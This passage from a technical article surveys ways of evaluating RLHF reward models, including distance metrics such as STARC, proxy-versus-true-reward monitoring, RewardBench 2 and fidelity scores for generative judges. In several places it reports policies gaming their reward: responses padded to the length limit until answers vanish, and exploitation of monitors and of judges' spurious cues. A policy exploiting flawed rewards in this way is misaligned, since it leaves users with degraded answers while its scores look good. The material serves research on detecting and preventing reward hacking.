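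Whether to ignore these differences depends on how the reward model is used. The reward model in this example ranks every reply correctly, but one fixed threshold for both subjects would discard good answers about laptops and keep bad ones about televisions. Ignoring scale can also mislead, because scale affects which policy is best under a fixed KL penalty. A distance of zero therefore guarantees the same best policy only when training has no such penalty, or when the developer adjusts the penalty's weight to match the scale.

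The 2020 paper proves that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of the policy that is best for the proxy. But to put a reward function into standard form, EPIC combines states and actions that may never occur together. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this requires evaluating a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses information about which transitions the environment allows.

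Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, identify a further difference that a distance should ignore. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 2 points for success and 0 for failure, while another gives 1 point either way. The average is the same, so the two rank all policies identically, but EPIC can treat them as different. STARC, a family of distances, replaces each reward with its average over the possible next states. In one version, the standard form is

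the average over S′ of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where V is the future reward that some fixed policy can expect from each state. The method then scales both functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. It needs samples of what happens after each action, so the result applies to one environment.

In return, STARC has stronger guarantees. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically. If someone replaces a policy with another that the proxy scores at least as high, then

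loss of true reward ≤ U × (best true reward − worst true reward) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some such replacement would do real harm. EPIC's limit uses the overall size of the true reward function instead of the difference between the best and worst policies. Shaping can make a reward function's values enormous while the best and worst policies differ by only one point, and then EPIC's limit is too loose to be useful. EPIC has no lower limit, since it can be above zero for rewards that rank every policy the same.

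Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that measures size and distance the same way as the other two. When they measured size and distance differently, the correlation for EPIC's standard form dropped to 0.052.

They also estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. The estimates put four alternative rewards in the expected order, from one that differed from the true reward only by shaping to one that was its exact opposite. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, but the estimate for the shaped reward was 0.90 when the true distance is zero, probably because the method counts all sampling noise as distance. Such estimates can rank reward functions, but using them in the regret formula would give a limit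 that is far too high. For language models, the larger obstacle is that nobody has the true reward as a function, so the distance can only be measured to a gold model, which has its own errors.

### Watching the gap during training

A fixed test set can't include responses that the policy hasn't yet learned to write, so developers can also track the proxy and the true reward during training. *Better Call Reward* did this with a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. It logged the true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but didn't use it for training.

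One of their measures is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent responses. Another, the regret gap, is

(rise in proxy since the start) − α × (rise in true reward since the start),

where α converts true reward into units of the proxy. The researchers fitted it to the first 10% of training, on the assumption that the two rewards move together in that period. At the end, the correlation was −0.02 and the regret gap was about 1.1. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

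The regret gap correctly signals a problem, but both measures are harder to interpret than they look. The correlation stayed close to zero throughout, so it showed that the proxy was uninformative but not when the policy began to exploit it. If the two rewards are unrelated from the start, α will also be close to zero, and the regret gap will measure only the rise in the proxy. A developer should first check that the two rewards are related under the starting policy.

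The definition of the true reward also hid most of the damage. Before training, the model answered 50% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average true reward of +0.10. Afterwards, it answered about 7% correctly and 4% wrongly, for an average of about +0.03. The true reward hardly moved because the model had mostly stopped answering. Its responses had grown until they reached the length limit, which may have cut off the final line where the answer belonged. Counting correct, wrong and missing answers separately would have made the loss of answers obvious.

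A third measure, meant to score how much a response looked like legal expertise, failed because it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. The researchers conclude that a monitor shouldn't share features with the proxy it is meant to check. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so the exact numbers could differ in another run.

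The true reward is easy to calculate for legal questions with yes-or-no answers. For open-ended replies, a developer could have people judge a small random sample at regular intervals. The sample should come from the current policy, and the judges shouldn't see the proxy's scores.

### Measuring outcomes that arrive later

For delayed consequences, the matched items are two judgements of the same response, one before the outcome and one after it. The developer has to decide in advance which outcome counts and when to measure it, for example whether a customer has returned a television within 30 days. Following up a random sample on a fixed date is better than waiting for signs of an outcome, because customers who stopped using the product may leave none. A comparison group of users should also get a second survey without any new information about the outcome.

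The uncertainty from missing answers can easily be larger than the effect being measured. Suppose a developer follows up 1,000 conversations, 400 users reply, and 80% of them are satisfied. If nothing is known about the other 600, satisfaction among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Records that don't depend on a reply, such as returned purchases, narrow this range.

To compare two assistants, the developer should assign users to them at random, since people who choose one assistant may differ from those who choose the other. Each person then uses only one assistant, so the comparison can't use matched items. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 20% to 23% requires about 2,900 completed follow-ups per assistant. If only 39% of conversations received a second rating, as in the BITE study, the developer would need about 7,500 conversations per assistant. The result would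 apply only to the outcome and waiting period tested.

### What a finite test set cannot show

If a reward model makes no mistakes on 1,000 random pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above one in a million would take about three million pairs without a mistake. These figures assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test. Skalse and colleagues note that this stops being true once a developer optimises a policy against the learned reward. The figures also don't limit what an attacker can find by searching for errors.

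## Do reward-model tests predict what happens in training?

Tests on fixed sets of responses predict fairly well how a reward model will do in best-of-n sampling, but are much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. A very low test score is a useful warning, but among reasonably good reward models, the one with the higher score can produce the worse policy.

### How RewardBench 2 works

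In the original RewardBench, a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually offers four responses, only one of them correct. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and about 70% are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier test had used. The researchers also removed any overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Otherwise a reward model might seem to predict a policy's test results only because both had been given the same questions.

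| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | The response with the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses appropriately |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked |
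| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers |

With four candidates, guessing picks the correct response 25% of the time. The format is also harder than choosing between two responses. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct colours.

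The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. This may mean some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

### Better at predicting sampling than training

Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their performance in best-of-n sampling. An 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the average quality of the picks was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many responses right that the choice mattered less. The correlation may therefore be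 lower for a developer who samples from a strong model.

The correlation between test rankings and later results may also be lower when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow an individual user's criteria. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with training results, and the two similar tests in its comparison did worse.

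Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the runs.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
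| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row had the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 and picked the best samples, but training against it barely improved the policy. The one in the second row scored 23 points lower and picked much worse samples, yet the policy trained against it gained six points.

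The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72 over all 17 runs. Three of the reward models were deliberately bad, trained on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72, while the correlation with best-of-n results stays positive, at 0.66.

The negative sign comes from five reward models that didn't match the training setup. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. The nine matched models scored between 50% and 69% on RewardBench 2, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so these figures show how much a policy can gain from a reward model but wouldn't reveal a collapse later in training.

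It isn't clear why a mismatch does so much harm. Tulu and Llama Instruct started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own lineage. But the mismatched Llama models were the best at picking among the Tulu policy's samples, so they could evidently judge its responses before training began. They may have scored the responses too close together, or become less accurate as the policy changed. A different score scale would also change the effect of the KL penalty, although the gap remained when the researchers used a second penalty strength.

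### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In 2024, Frick and colleagues created Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to examine which measures of a reward model predict the outcome of RLHF, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). One part of PPE uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and the other uses right and wrong answers to five public tests. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that Frick and colleagues checked the predictions with DPO, which leaves out the new responses a policy learns to write during reinforcement learning.

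Malik and colleagues also ran PPE on their 17 reward models, and it was similarly poor at predicting PPO results for the mismatched ones. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation between PPE scores and PPO results is −0.72 for the right-or-wrong part and −0.29 for the human votes. With 14 runs, −0.29 could easily be chance.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy also predicts training badly for reasons other than mismatch. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which similarly accurate reward models led to markedly different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO also use the gaps between them. If the responses a policy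 usually writes all get nearly the same score, training hardly changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

the average of (r(x, y) − m)² over responses y drawn from π,

where m is the average score of those responses. The reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

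Suppose a policy gives replies A, B and C a third of the time each, and almost never writes D, which is gibberish.

| Reply | True reward | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The accurate model orders all six pairs correctly. The less accurate model swaps B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. But its reward variance is about 0.14, compared with 0.00007 for the accurate model. Almost all of the accurate model's reward range is the gap between the other replies and a low-scoring one that the policy never writes.

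A simple policy-gradient step adds

step size × probability × (score − average score)

to the logarithm of each reply's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a step size of 3, the accurate model raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 33.7% and the average true reward from 0.500 to 0.503. The less accurate model raises them to 49.7% and 0.598, despite its mistake. Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which would remove most of this difference, but rescaling very small gaps also magnifies any noise in them.

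Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. The paper also proves that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

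To test the theory, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and measured true reward with a gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, along with the gold model.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
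|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed, low-variance scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the gold model. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. Low variance therefore explains slow progress, but accuracy still matters for avoiding overoptimisation.

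After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. There were only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to have perfect accuracy but low variance, so the negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

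High variance isn't sufficient either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained against it gained the most on the reward they were trained on, but not on the gold reward. The reward model that raised the gold reward the most differed from policy to policy.

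### Mistakes that training ignores or benefits from

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes matter far more than others in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's starting average. A wrong score also does little harm if the policy almost never writes the response being scored, but that guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, so rare overrated responses can still become a problem.

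Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent reply 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a useless one 49% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.31. By the formula above, the first step adds 21 times as much to the logarithm of the mediocre reply's probability as to that of the excellent one, because the policy writes the mediocre reply so often. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall on such replies for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre reply at 0 would steer the policy away from it.

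Versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write an analysis before choosing between two responses. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three tests. The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and instruction following when Qwen3-14B supplied the reward, but its results collapsed when RRM-32B did.

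The researchers attribute the difference to the judges' reasons for their verdicts. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, while the other is cold. A judge that prefers the sympathetic reply because of its bullets is correct, but a policy trained on its verdicts could earn reward by adding bullets to a cold reply.

Spurious correctness is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reasons. To measure it, Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference.

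| Test | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They combine the two measures in a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

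fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

On HelpSteer3, this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

The proposed remedy, R-Align, trains a judge by reinforcement learning and rewards it only if both its verdict and its reasons are right. The table compares three versions of the 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3. The last column gives the average test score of a policy trained against each judge. Before this training, the policy scored 53.9.

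| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the verdicts made the judge more accurate but its reasons worse. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, rewarding the reasons too barely changed accuracy (73.1% versus 72.9%) but raised the policy's result from 57.6 to 59.7.

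Across seven judges, fidelity on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with policy results, while accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37. Most of this gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published figures give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy therefore predicted policy results reasonably well for those six but failed for RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed and for which a warning would have been most useful.

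R-Align's gains may come partly from learning from a stronger model, since Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference explanations for training. For most of the training data, it wrote them after seeing the correct verdict. Gemini-3-Pro's checks agreed well with human ones, but on a sample of only 53 cases. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

### Do robustness scores predict failure better?

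If policies fail by exploiting a reward model's weaknesses, stress tests might predict training results better than ordinary accuracy does. Several experiments suggest this. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that RewardBench was a useful guide overall, but that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward model, described earlier, also trained a slightly better policy despite slightly lower accuracy on ordinary pairs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that monitors with random errors worked better in training than realistic monitors of similar initial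 accuracy, whose errors a policy can learn to exploit.

These experiments don't show that a robustness score measured in advance predicts which reward models will fail. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses a more direct design for process reward models. It uses altered inputs and targeted attacks to look for weaknesses, then trains a small policy on competition mathematics and tracks both reward and accuracy. But it trains against only two reward models, which is too few to estimate how well such a score predicts failure.

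In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report a strong link between training results and another kind of test. They train a simple classifier on a reward model's hidden states to measure how much information they contain about six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. Across ten reward models, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with PPO win rates for every quality. However, the reward models and the policy all came from the Llama family, and the reward models differed only in size and amount of training data. Many measures that improve with more data would do well in such a comparison. It also doesn't test the larger mismatches between reward model and policy a developer might encounter when choosing among public reward models.

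### Which test for which use?

Accuracy is a sensible basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling. The most relevant test would use prompts from the intended application, with several responses to each from the same model that will generate responses in use. A developer who plans to sample hundreds of responses per prompt should test with that many, because a reward model that chooses well among four may still overrate a rare response that a small sample would probably miss.

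A benchmark can rule out poor reward models for training a policy, but it can't identify the best of the rest. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the published reward model. The developer can then sample responses from the starting policy and measure accuracy and reward variance on them. A short training run, with quality measured independently of the reward model, would test the reward model and policy together. The run should continue past the first improvement, because neither early gains nor a good starting variance rules out a later collapse.

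RewardBench 2 compares only responses to the same prompt, so it can't show whether scores are comparable between prompts. Developers who grade deployed outputs against a fixed pass mark therefore need a different test. They should have people label a random sample of those outputs across many prompts, then count how many bad outputs pass and how many good ones fail. If users can gain from misleading the grader, they should also test the grader with deliberate attacks.
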